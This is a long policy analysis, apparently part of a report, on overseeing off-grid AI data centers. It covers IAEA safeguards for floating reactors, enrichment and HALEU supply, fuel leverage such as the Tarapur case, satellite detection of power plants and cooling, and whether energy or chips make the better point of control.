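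The plan has weaknesses. It depends on Russia inviting inspectors to the loading, which no agreement requires it to do. It also relies mainly on seals, while some large land plants have two independent devices on each possible route, so that one still works if the other fails. Prosyanov and colleagues do not think the seals need to send readings to the IAEA remotely, but without remote readings, inspectors would have to visit often to meet the three-month target for used fuel. The IAEA has not yet agreed to any of this, and the final arrangement would go into a separate document for each barge.

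### Who declares a reactor in the exclusive economic zone?

Indonesia is clearly responsible for the barge in the Indonesian example because it is in port, but responsibility is less clear farther out. The IAEA's model agreement covers a country's civilian nuclear work "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". On land, these three tests usually point to the same government. A barge 50 miles off Indonesia, however, could be outside Indonesian territory, fly the Russian flag and be operated by a Russian crew.

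Marc Fialkoff, a nuclear security specialist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, discusses this problem in the chapter on floating reactors in Kraska and Lagdami's book. He found no IAEA guidance on which test takes priority. Asked about this at an IAEA symposium in 2023, a lawyer for the agency replied that each country determines where its agreement applies, and that for the EEZ it should decide with the law of the sea in mind.

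Fialkoff's answer follows from the chapter's distinction between installations and ships. The coastal state should declare a fixed plant and admit inspectors, while the flag state is responsible for one that still counts as a ship. Fialkoff argued in an earlier article, *The Floating Chameleon*, that a floating plant can be a facility at one stage of its life and a means of transport at another.

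This reading of the law is sound for a fixed plant, because the coastal state has jurisdiction over installations in its EEZ and jurisdiction is one of the three tests in the model agreement. It also puts the duty on the government best placed to send people aboard. Fialkoff is wary of private deals between the two countries, because a host could use one to hand its duties to the supplier.

The three tests may not need to be ranked. They are joined by "or", so passing any one of them may be enough, and two governments might both have to declare the same reactor. Double reporting would be a nuisance but would leave no gap. There would be a gap if each government said the other was responsible for the reactor, and the IAEA's reply at the symposium does not rule that out.

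A barge that moves every few months would complicate safeguards further. Under Fialkoff's rule, responsibility could pass from the coastal state to the flag state each time the crew raised the anchor. If the barge flew a Russian flag, the reactor would go from compulsory to voluntary inspection and back. The IAEA could avoid this by getting both governments to agree in advance that its seals stay on throughout.

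Fialkoff's rule also would not require inspections of a plant fixed in the exclusive economic zone (EEZ) of a nuclear-weapon state, such as one off California or in the Russian Arctic, because the coastal state's safeguards agreement is voluntary.

### The high seas, and a flag state without an agreement

There is no coastal state on the high seas, but safeguards still apply there because the phrase "under its control anywhere" sets no geographic limit. If a reactor barge flew the flag of Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands, all non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT, that country would have to declare the reactor and let inspectors aboard. Reaching a moving platform in mid-ocean would be expensive, and a small registry would have to build a nuclear accounting system from scratch.

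If the flag state had no safeguards agreement in force, the barge's registration there would not give the IAEA a right to inspect the reactor. The IAEA could inspect only if another country with an agreement accepted that the reactor was under its jurisdiction or control, for example because that country had launched the barge or one of its government agencies ran the reactor. Government control would be harder to establish if the operator were privately owned.

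But such a barge should never get its fuel legally. The NPT forbids its members to supply reactors or fuel to a non-weapon state without safeguards, and the main exporting countries also require a comprehensive safeguards agreement. An owner might try to get around this by changing the barge's flag after delivery. Under a comprehensive agreement, the old flag state would have to notify the IAEA before transferring the fuel to another country, and a change of flag at sea should presumably count as a transfer.

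The easier way to avoid inspection on the high seas is to fly the flag of a nuclear-weapon state. An American company could anchor an American reactor in mid-ocean under the American flag with no obligation to admit IAEA inspectors. The company would still need the NRC's approval.

### What would inspectors learn about the computers?

In a non-weapon state, the IAEA would know about a nuclear-powered data center earlier and in more detail than most outsiders. It would know the reactor's location and capacity before construction or import. Whitlock and colleagues expect inspectors to monitor all the energy that small reactors supply, including heat, to help them check how the operator is running the plant. Based on the figures for Newkirk and colleagues' model site, a reactor that delivers 100 MW could run about 76,000 GPUs. Inspectors could also use several months of readings to see whether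 demand was steady, but they could not tell AI training from other heavy computing.

Many countries have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors broader access and requires the government to provide a general description of every building on a nuclear site, including its use. The barge that ABS designed has computer halls between the reactors, so the government might have to declare the data center. In Atomarine's design, the reactor is on a separate vessel, so inspectors might never board the barge with the chips.

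The IAEA does not collect this information for AI regulators. Under the model agreement, it may collect only the minimum it needs and may not pass what it learns to any other government, company or person. It needs the consent of the countries concerned to share even summaries about nuclear material. However, the host government already has the same facts, because it supplied many of them, and its AI regulator could ask for them if national law allowed.

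Inspectors also cannot refuse permission for a data center or switch off its reactor. The model agreement requires them to avoid "undue interference" with a plant's operation. The Board can call on a government to take urgent action, but only to verify that nuclear material has not gone into weapons. An operator with perfect fuel records could train any AI model without breaking the agreement.

Regular visits by foreign inspectors do make a site hard to keep secret. A government that wanted to hide a large AI project would be unwise to power it with a reactor instead of a gas plant, which those inspectors don't visit.

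Governments that wanted IAEA inspectors to also count chips would need a new agreement, because current safeguards agreements exist for the "exclusive purpose" of checking that nuclear material is not used in weapons. They could copy much of the procedure, including declarations, seals and surprise visits. If they also copied the exemption for the five weapon states, the agreement would not cover the United States and China, which build the most capable AI models.

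## Does control of reactor fuel give control over nuclear-powered computing?

The companies that make reactor fuel and the governments that license its export can withhold it. IAEA inspectors can count the fuel but cannot withhold it. Withholding fuel could keep a new private reactor from starting, but would take years to shut down one that already had its fuel.

### From the mine to the reactor

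Uranium goes through four stages before it reaches a reactor:

1. *Mining.* Mines sell uranium oxide. Only 0.7 percent of the uranium in it is uranium-235, the kind whose atoms split readily. Kazakhstan is the largest producer, and Canada and Australia also export a lot.
2. *Conversion.* A chemical plant turns the oxide into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at a fairly low temperature.
3. *Enrichment.* Centrifuges spin the gas 50,000 to 70,000 times a minute. The heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall, which leaves slightly more uranium-235 near the middle. The gas passes through many machines in turn, called a cascade, until it reaches the right concentration.
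4. *Fabrication.* A factory turns the enriched gas into solid fuel, shaped for a particular type of reactor.

Of these steps in making reactor fuel, enrichment has the fewest sellers. The US Geological Survey counts commercial fuel factories in 12 countries and five conversion plants, one each in Canada, China, France, Russia and the United States. Three companies do most of the enrichment for foreign customers. Conversion has almost as few suppliers, but it is ordinary industrial chemistry. Governments guard the designs of enrichment centrifuges because the same machines can make uranium for bombs.

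The shares below come from adding up the 2025 plant capacities published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Capacity is in separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment.

| Company | Location of plants | Capacity, million SWU a year | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosatom | Russia | 29.0 | 44% |
| Urenco | Britain, Netherlands, Germany, United States | 17.5 | 27% |
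| CNNC | China | About 11 | 17% |
| Orano | France | 7.5 | 11% |

The British and Dutch governments and two German utilities own Urenco. CNNC, a Chinese state company, mainly supplies China but wants to export more, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*.

### How much enrichment a gigawatt takes

A separative work unit measures the effort of splitting uranium into a richer part and a poorer part:

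SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x) ÷ x)

F is the weight of uranium fed in, P the weight of enriched product and W the weight of the leftover uranium, or tails, all in kilograms. The lowercase letters are the share of uranium-235 in each. A plant that leaves 0.25 percent in the tails needs about 10.4 kg of natural uranium and 7.9 SWU to make 1 kg of uranium enriched to 5 percent. If it leaves only 0.20 percent, it needs less uranium, 9.4 kg, but more enrichment work, 8.9 SWU.

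A typical 1 GW reactor needs about 140,000 separative work units (SWU) of enrichment a year, according to the World Nuclear Association. At 7.9 SWU per kilogram, that produces about 18 tonnes of fuel and uses roughly 0.2 percent of the world's enrichment capacity. Fueling reactors to supply the 5 GW that forecasters expected a leading AI company to have by the end of 2026 would take only about 1 percent.

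Enrichment is a trivial cost for an AI company. American reactor owners paid an average of $108.70 per SWU in 2025, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026), so a year's enrichment for a gigawatt costs about $15 million. A gigawatt of AI computing earns that in half a day, by Thomas's revenue figures. A supplier who wanted to influence such a customer would have to refuse to sell, because raising the price would achieve very little.

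### HALEU is much scarcer

Many new reactors need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains 5 to 20 percent uranium-235. A higher share of uranium-235 allows a smaller core that runs longer between refuelings. TerraPower's Natrium, X-energy's Xe-100, Oklo's Aurora and many microreactors use HALEU. The reactors on Russia's icebreakers and floating plants also run on uranium enriched to this range. Large water-cooled reactors, such as the AP1000s planned for Project Matador, don't need it.

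Licensing and logistics limit the supply of this fuel more than physics does. By the formula above, 1 kg of uranium at 19.75 percent takes about 41 SWU, but three-quarters of that work goes into reaching 5 percent. The last quarter is hard to buy because few plants are licensed to do it. Above 10 percent, uranium needs stricter security and different licensing. In 2024, a shortage of approved cylinders kept Centrus, the only American producer, from delivering the 900 kg expected that year.

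Centrus runs 16 centrifuges in Piketon, Ohio, which can make about 900 kg of HALEU a year. If advanced reactors get as much electricity from each kilogram of uranium-235 as ordinary ones do, that output would sustain at most 200 MW. A new reactor also needs several years' worth of fuel at once for its first core. Making 900 kg of HALEU from natural uranium would take about 37,000 SWU, roughly ten times what SIPRI says the centrifuges can do in a year, so Centrus must depend on uranium that another plant has already enriched.

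Power Magazine's *Centrus Signs $900M DOE Contract* reports that Centrus had made a total of more than 1,900 kg of HALEU by mid-June 2026. *Centrus finalizes HALEU contract with the Department of Energy* (2026), published by IPFM, a panel of independent nuclear experts, questioned whether the company had produced the second 1,000 kg. Under the $900 million contract, Centrus will expand production to 12 tonnes a year, with the first new capacity due by 2029. It shipped the first new centrifuge to Piketon in October, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus ships first centrifuge for Piketon plant expansion* (2026).

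Lack of fuel has already delayed one well-funded developer. In December 2022, TerraPower postponed its first plant, in Wyoming, by at least two years because Russia had been the only commercial source of HALEU, the enriched uranium the plant needs. Other developers are now reserving supplies from Centrus. From 2029, Centrus is to deliver fuel for up to five reactors to Oklo, which plans to power Meta's data centers (World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo HALEU agreement to support reactor deployment* (2026)). Centrus's chief executive says the big cloud companies are pushing "faster and stronger" to secure fuel before they commit money to a project. Developers will also need a company to convert enriched uranium gas into the metal or oxide their reactors use, and no company yet sells that service commercially for HALEU.

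The shortage may not last beyond the early 2030s. IPFM's *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026) lists a Urenco line in England that is due to produce up to 27 tonnes of HALEU a year from 2031. If Urenco and Centrus both carry out their plans, Western output would grow more than fortyfold.

### The ban on Russian uranium

The United States has found it hard to give up its largest foreign supplier, Russia. The *Prohibiting Russian Uranium Imports Act* (2024) bans Russian low-enriched uranium, including HALEU, from August 2024 until the end of 2040. The Secretary of Energy can waive the ban if a reactor or nuclear company has no viable alternative, or if the import is in the national interest. Waivers may cover up to 464 tonnes in 2026, enough to fuel about 26 GW of ordinary reactors, and must end by January 1, 2028.

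Russia still provided 26 percent of the enrichment that American reactor owners bought in 2025, more than the 23 percent that came from plants in the United States. Russian enrichment sales to EU utilities rose 12 percent that year, according to The Northern Miner's *Europe’s Russian uranium reliance grows, Sprott says*.

Russia could have used this dependence to put pressure on the United States. According to Morgan Lewis' *Congress passes legislation to ban imports of Russian uranium* (2024), the Department of Energy acknowledged during hearings on the law that Russia might stop exports first. Russia restricted exports to the United States in November 2024 but kept licensing individual shipments. A sudden stop would have cost Russia sales without closing many reactors soon. At the end of 2025, American reactor owners held 118 million pounds of uranium, nearly three times what they had loaded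 that year, although some of it still needed enrichment.

### What export rules require

A company needs an export license from its own government to sell reactor fuel abroad. Most exporting governments follow the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 members include the United States, Russia, China and France. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the group changes them only by consensus. They require a buyer that is not a nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, promise not to make explosives with the fuel, protect the fuel from theft and get the supplier's consent before passing it on.

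American law also requires the buyer's government to first sign a cooperation agreement with the United States, known as a 123 agreement after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The agreement normally gives the United States a say over whether the buyer may resell the fuel, enrich it further or extract plutonium from it after use. The United States can demand the material back if the buyer tests a nuclear explosive or ends safeguards, but the agreement doesn't commit it to collecting used fuel, which most suppliers refuse to take back. Rosatom's plan to bring its export barges home with their used fuel on board is therefore unusual, and it would also give Russia control over every refueling.

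The rule most relevant to AI is the promise of peaceful use. American agreements generally forbid "any other military purpose" as well as bombs, and IPFM notes that China cannot use material from reactors with Russian fuel and technology for military purposes. A supplier would have a weak case for arguing that a reactor powering a military AI system breaks such a promise, because governments have applied these promises to the uranium and plutonium rather than to the electricity, and ordinary power plants already supply military bases.

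Peaceful-use promises to foreign governments can bind even a great power. The United States needs uranium free of such promises for its weapons programs and naval reactors, so it is paying the company BWXT to develop a new source of this "unobligated" uranium.

Nothing in the suppliers' guidelines prevents a fuel supplier from adding a new condition to its contracts, such as requiring the customer to report large training runs. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members access to peaceful nuclear energy, and buyers would complain that an AI condition has nothing to do with proliferation. They could also buy from a supplier that did not impose the condition.

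### What happened at Tarapur

The United States tried to use fuel as leverage over India. Under a 1963 agreement, it built the Tarapur power station near Bombay and promised to supply all the plant's enriched uranium until 1993. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 it passed a law that gave India two years to open all its nuclear plants to inspection or lose the fuel.

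India refused, but the United States mostly kept supplying fuel. Prime Minister Morarji Desai told the Lok Sabha, India's lower house, in 1978 that a 7.6-tonne shipment due in September 1977 was late because Congress was still debating the law. President Carter then overrode American nuclear regulators to let fuel through. In May 1980 the State Department said the United States planned to license nearly 40 more tonnes partly because it wanted closer ties with India during the crises in Afghanistan and Iran, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium* (1980).

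In July 1982 Washington proposed that France take over the fuel supply, the Indian foreign minister told the Rajya Sabha (1982), the upper house of India's parliament. *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”*, a historian's account, explains that American officials wanted a supplier that was neither American nor Soviet, so that Moscow would not gain influence. Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reports that France in turn ended its supply when the original agreement expired. China provided fuel in 1995.

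The pressure achieved little. Tarapur stayed under safeguards, but India never accepted them at all its plants, and it tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. India had two advantages in the dispute. Tarapur was its only power station that needed enriched uranium, since the others used different designs. According to Business India (1993), India also held Tarapur's used fuel and claimed the right to extract plutonium from it if the Americans broke the contract. A data center operator could not make a comparable threat, but like India, it could have another source of power that does not depend on the fuel supplier.

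Sarkar (2018) found that some State Department officials had favored selling reactors abroad because being the supplier would give the United States "the maximum control". The Tarapur case only partly supports this view. The United States had influence while it was supplying India, but using that influence meant stopping the supply, and the influence would then pass to another country.

### Cutting off a data center

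Refusing fuel would work slowly against a reactor that is already running. Land reactors run 12 to 18 months between refuelings, and Russia's marine reactors run three to seven years, long enough for 10 to 25 frontier training runs of 100 days each. Even after a missed refueling, operators can often keep a reactor going for weeks or months at falling power. A gigawatt gas plant that depends on a tanker every three weeks would run short of fuel almost at once if deliveries stopped.

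An operator who expected to lose its fuel supply could also stockpile fuel. A year's supply for a one-gigawatt reactor takes up about two cubic meters as pellets, and at that rate a 20 MW training run consumes about 100 kg of enriched uranium. Buying years of fuel in advance would cost little compared with other AI spending, but the owner would need a license to store it, and a large unexplained order would attract attention.

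Refusing to supply fuel is much more effective before the first core arrives, especially against a private company with a HALEU reactor. In 2025 the Energy Department chose which developers would receive HALEU from its own supplies, and it could have asked them to report on the data centers they planned to power. That opportunity is shrinking because Centrus now intends to run its existing cascade commercially and sell directly to customers. The government would still have to license any American reactor and its fuel, so attaching conditions to the fuel supply would add little to its legal power at home. Such conditions would matter more abroad, where American regulators cannot shut a reactor down.

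A small state that hosts a Russian nuclear power barge would be in the weakest position. Only Rosatom could refuel the barge, and changing to another manufacturer's fuel takes years even for ordinary reactors. Ukraine loaded its first trial fuel from the American company Westinghouse in 2005 and stopped buying from Russia only in 2022. But Russia would hold this leverage and might use it for purposes unrelated to safe AI.

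Small states with ordinary reactors have some protection against a fuel cutoff. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, and Russia holds another at Angarsk, for countries that lose their supply for political reasons. A country with a good safeguards record that lost its fuel over an AI dispute might qualify. The reserves hold uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, so they would not help a country whose reactor runs on HALEU.

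Reactor fuel gives outsiders almost no control over the governments most likely to host frontier AI. Russia and China enrich their own uranium. The United States cannot enrich all the uranium it needs, which Power Magazine puts at about 15 million SWU a year, but Urenco's plant in New Mexico had reached 4.65 million SWU a year by April 2026. That is enough for about 33 GW of ordinary reactors, and in an emergency the government could give data centers priority over other customers. The other large Western suppliers are in allied countries, and France is promoting nuclear power for AI. American HALEU reactors are more vulnerable to outside control for now, but the obvious outside supplier is Russia, whose uranium the United States has already banned.

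Control of reactor fuel also gives less leverage over a campus that starts on gas, as Crusoe's in Texas is due to do. If the uranium never arrived, the owner would have to buy more gas, but the computers could keep running.

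## Can satellites find large off-grid power plants?

Courts, inspectors and navies can act only against a site they know about. An off-grid data center never appears in a utility's connection queue, so outsiders have to find it some other way, and its power plant is usually the biggest clue. Analysts can easily recognize a large gas plant on land in satellite images once they know roughly where to look, but a barge among other ships is harder to identify. Satellite images also don't show what the computers are doing.

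### What each sensor detects

The European Sentinel and American Landsat programs publish their images for free. Private companies sell sharper images, which customers can order for a particular place and day.

| Sensor | What it records | Resolution | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical | Reflected sunlight | 10 m (Sentinel-2); about 30 cm commercially | About every 5 days; commercial images to order |
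| Thermal infrared | Heat from surfaces | 100 m (Landsat); 3.5 m (HotSat-2) | About every 8 days; HotSat-2 to order |
| Nitrogen dioxide | Exhaust gas in the air | About 5.5 × 3.5 km (Sentinel-5P) | Daily |
| Night lights | Lamps and flares | About 750 m (US weather satellites) | Nightly |
| Radar | Echoes of microwave pulses | About 5 × 20 m (Sentinel-1); under 1 m commercially | Every 6 to 12 days; commercial images to order |
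| Ship tracking | Identity and position that a ship broadcasts | Tens of meters | Every few seconds near a receiver, less often at sea |

Clouds block all of these except radar and ship tracking.

Nitrogen dioxide readings work best on dirty plants. xAI's permanent plant in Mississippi may emit 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or about 12 grams a second. One Sentinel-5P measurement covers 19 square kilometers, so that exhaust would probably be indistinguishable from the traffic fumes of greater Memphis. The company's first, dirtier turbines there would be easier to detect.

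Night lights can reveal a new site in a desert or far out at sea, but a warehouse or a fishing fleet can be just as bright. Radar detects steel hulls in any weather. Analysts compare these detections with ship-tracking signals to find vessels that have stopped broadcasting, a method governments already use to enforce sanctions.

Neither radar nor optical cameras can detect a data center 30 meters underwater. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, suggest watching the builders instead. They count only about 60 cable-laying ships worldwide, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site would need.

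### Estimating power from cooling fans

Epoch AI, the research group that ranks the largest AI campuses, gets many of its power figures by counting cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that AI chips produce so much heat that the coolers usually sit outside or on the roof, where a 30 cm image shows their individual fans. Epoch AI compared the fans and floor area of hundreds of commercial coolers with their rated capacity, and uses the result in this formula:

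computing power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed almost exactly the same figure. Where Epoch AI had another estimate, the model's results were 77 to 118 percent of it.

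The method depends on recognizing the type of cooler. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious outside fans, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. A site that never joins the grid may not need the usual kind of substation, but it does need a power plant, which analysts can also measure. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of power per building from sources that included the turbines, the substations and the coolers. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW.

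### Finding a site and checking on it

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a likely range of 30 to 79 percent. It concentrates on large and recent sites, mostly in the United States, so the capacity it misses is not necessarily hidden. Its analysts also usually know roughly where to look. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for cleared land, then matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

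Software may be able to do more of this searching. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a program that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its test images but none below that size. A barge or campus large enough for a 20 MW frontier training run would exceed that threshold. But this was a single test on a limited sample, and the detection rate for real data centers doesn't show how often the program would mistake ordinary factories for them.

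Searching a large area also costs money. The Federation of American Scientists study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of commercial images at $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Imaging all of Texas once would therefore cost at least $10 million, which a government could easily afford but a nonprofit probably couldn't. According to the study, optical images are better for following construction at a known site than for finding new ones.

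Satellites are very good at finding large off-grid power plants. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. A satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Cleanview, the data firm that exposed the lack of building work at Project Matador, makes similar checks on private power plants across the United States. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) describes Cleanview's new tracker, which combines images with air permits for more than 100 gas plants. An August image shows four finished blocks of gas engines at Novva's campus in West Jordan, Utah. The plant is among the largest of its kind in operation, and it started up with almost no press coverage.

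### Which turbines are running?

A thermal image can show how many of the turbines visible in an optical image are hot. In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal nonprofit, sent a photographer over Colossus 1 in a plane with a handheld thermal camera. The images showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*. SELC (2025) noted that local officials had claimed only 15 were in use.

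The news outlet Floodlight repeated the exercise at Southaven with a drone in late January 2026. According to Gillies in *Inside the reporting*, reporter Evan Simon launched the drone from a resident's backyard across the street because flight limits over a nearby park would have kept it too low to see past the trees. Simon showed the images to three experts, including a former head of air enforcement at the EPA. They concluded that at least 15 of the 27 turbines were running. The images covered only one day, but public records obtained for Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* showed that 18 turbines had run since November.

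Both surveys needed someone close to the plant. HotSat-2, a satellite that the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, might make such surveys possible from orbit. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that the satellite recorded activity at a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced the first products, and that a night image showed an Australian gas plant running at half capacity. SatVu sells these images, so its account is partly advertising. Still, turbines are at least as promising a target as refineries.

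Coarser thermal images of the surrounding land are much less useful. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) summarizes a study of 12 data centers near Tokyo that used 13 years of satellite data. At night, when waste heat should be easiest to notice, the sites were hardly warmer than before the data centers were built. By day they were about 2°C cooler, because the roofs reflect more sunlight than the fields they replaced. In other climates, the nighttime warming began during construction, before any servers were running, and matched the warming at warehouses.

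### How much heat goes into the water?

The power plant gives off heat in addition to the heat from the chips. A typical reactor produces about two units of waste heat for each unit of electricity, while the less efficient *Akademik Lomonosov* produces more than three. By the formula for the nuclear barge's cooling water, 100 MW of heat warms about 24 cubic meters of water per second by 1°C. The table applies this to a data center that draws 100 MW.

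| Power source | Waste heat from the plant | Total heat into the sea | Flow that it warms by 1°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, waves or a cable | Almost none on site | 100 MW | 24 m³ per second |
| Simple gas turbines, 35% efficient | 186 MW, mostly into the air | 100 MW | 24 m³ per second |
| Typical reactor | 200 MW | 300 MW | 71 m³ per second |
| Reactor like the *Lomonosov*'s | 330 MW | 430 MW | 102 m³ per second |

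Chin and colleagues give a slightly lower estimate of the heat that reaches the cooling water, 85 to 90 MW for a 100 MW data center. They expect the water to leave the site 3 to 5°C warmer than its surroundings. That difference is easy to measure at the outlet, but a 4°C difference falls to 0.4°C once the discharged water has mixed with nine times its volume of surrounding water.

Developers report that their data centers warm the sea only slightly. The contractor for China's Hainan seabed site found that the nearby sea had warmed by less than 1°C, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Are underwater data centers sustainable for AI infrastructure?*. An onshore data center in Sines, Portugal, returns its cooling water to the Atlantic about 1°C warmer. Sea surface temperature varies naturally by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in relatively stable waters, so a rise of 1°C over a wide area would stand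 out. Landsat might miss a rise confined to the water around an outlet, because each of its thermal pixels averages an area 100 meters across.

Teague and colleagues estimated that a 150 to 200 MW cluster on the seabed would change the surface temperature of most open coastal water by less than natural variation. In very calm water, 150 MW could warm the surface by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when only the top layer mixes. HotSat-2's sharper images would not solve the problem, because it lacks the pair of infrared channels that scientists use to correct sea temperatures for moisture in the air. Satellites that have both channels produce much coarser images.

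Researchers have used satellites to follow warm water from a very large plant, South Korea's 5,900 MW Younggwang nuclear plant, for up to 100 km. If the plant produces two units of waste heat per unit of electricity, it releases nearly 12,000 MW of heat into the sea, about 60 times as much as the nuclear data center barge that ABS designed would.

### Five kinds of site

| Site | Clearest sign | Where present sensors fall short |
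|---|---|---|
| Gas campus on land | The plant | Small plants look like ordinary industry |
| Gas barge in port | The plant, meaning the hull and its exhaust stacks | Seawater cooling may leave no fans to count |
| Offshore wind array | The plant | Images don't show whether the power goes to chips or to shore |
| Reactor barge | Heat in calm water, otherwise the hull | Currents and other warm discharges obscure the heat |
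| Scattered wave nodes | Supply traffic, especially towing | Each node is small, low in the water and nearly heatless |

Fuel deliveries can confirm what satellite images of a gas-powered site suggest. Ship-tracking data would show the tankers that regularly supply a gigawatt plant at sea, but a barge that loads all the fuel for a 20 MW training run at once would not produce this pattern of deliveries.

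On land, the gas arrives by pipeline, and satellites can occasionally detect methane released along the line. On October 5, 2026, a compressor station on the line to xAI's Mississippi plant vented about 219 tonnes of methane in an emergency shutdown. At least three satellites detected the gas, in a cloud up to 5.5 km long, according to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *马斯克xAI供气站疑放气219吨甲烷，卫星拍到气团飘过高中附近* (2026). The local emergency agency had received no notice of the release. Monitoring can't rely on such releases because they are accidental.

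A reactor barge may run for years on one core, so it has no regular fuel deliveries to track. A wind array needs no fuel deliveries either, but its large turbines are easy to see. Mocean's chief executive told the Wall Street Journal that the company's wave nodes "would basically be invisible" from land, TechSpot reports. One 500-kilowatt node would warm only about 120 liters of seawater a second by 1°C. But Mocean wants to group nodes into clusters of up to 100 MW, and a cluster that size would have 200 nodes and regular visits from service vessels, making it much easier to find than a single node.

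Barges also give analysts less time to spot a plant. Colossus 1 took about four months to go from site work to running its first chips, and Sentinel-2 would have passed over the site more than 20 times in that period. A barge is built in a shipyard, where it may look like any other hull, and arrives finished. During a 100-day training run, Sentinel-2 would pass over about 20 times and the two Landsat satellites about 12, but clouds would spoil some of the images.

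### Does the plant power AI?

A power plant beside a building full of cooling equipment probably serves computers, but the computers may not be running AI. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. These mines, like AI data centers, use a lot of power around the clock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers.

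Epoch AI can usually make the distinction because it knows who owns the site. If it has no direct information about the chips, it assumes the site contains the ones its owner has been buying. For a barge whose owner is unknown, the same method would give a rough power figure but little basis for guessing the chips.

Identifying the training run is even harder, because several companies can share a site. At Colossus 2, which analysts have studied closely, xAI trains and runs Grok, while other companies, including Anthropic, have rented computing, according to 凤凰网. Even perfect satellite images of every turbine there would not show whose model was using the power.

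Purchase records can fill some of these gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, although knowing the owner does not always reveal where the chips are. Suppliers of other specialized data center equipment also keep records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that tracking chips from one holder to the next, and protecting staff who report violations, could work even if a developer spread its training over many small sites. Satellite images are least useful for such sites. Staff might also know which model is being trained, which satellites cannot detect.

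Satellite images would help inspectors choose which data centers to visit. Once inside, inspectors could count the chips and check for hidden rooms. The IAEA already combines satellite images with inspections for nuclear safeguards, and has its own team of image analysts. No international body has a comparable right to enter data centers.

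## Is energy a stronger or weaker point of control than chips?

A government that wants to oversee AI through its physical inputs has to decide whether to monitor energy or chips, and which to withhold from a developer who breaks the rules. Satellite images can reveal a large power plant but not how many chips it serves. Chip sales records can identify the buyer, though they don't always show where the chips are. The usual test comes from Sastry and colleagues (2024), who named four properties that make computing power governable: detectability, excludability (whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it), quantifiability and supply chain concentration.

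They rated computing power "high" on all four, and data, algorithms and skilled staff lower on each. They did not rate energy, but the same test works for it:

| Property | AI chips | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Large clusters, mostly by their power and cooling | Large plants, but small ones look like ordinary industry |
| Excludable | Makers can refuse to sell, but buyers can resell | Utilities can refuse, but a site can make its own power |
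| Quantifiable | Number of chips times speed | Easy to meter, but hard to convert into computing |
| Few suppliers | Yes, at several stages | No, apart from enriched uranium and large turbines |

Energy's greatest strength as a point of control is its detectability. Chips in a warehouse are no easier to find than other electronics, and they become conspicuous only when thousands of them draw power and give off heat.

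A site's power use is a poor measure of how much computing it does, because newer chips do more computing per watt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, estimates that new chips' computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 20 MW site with new chips does about four times as much computing as one with three-year-old chips.

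Chips and energy also differ in when a government can use them for control. A maker can refuse to sell a chip, but the chip keeps working once the buyer has it. A data center needs power constantly, so cutting the power would stop it at once, but on an off-grid site the owner controls the power supply. Some treaty proposals would make chips controllable after sale too, through built-in software that stops a chip unless the owner keeps renewing a license.

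### Who makes the chips?

The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips. TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* puts its share of the market for AI graphics processors at 88 percent. The manufacturing stages are even more concentrated, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe:

1. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.
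2. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make almost all of the world's most advanced processors.
3. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only makers of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy.
4. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging that joins the processor to its memory, and no other company can match its scale.

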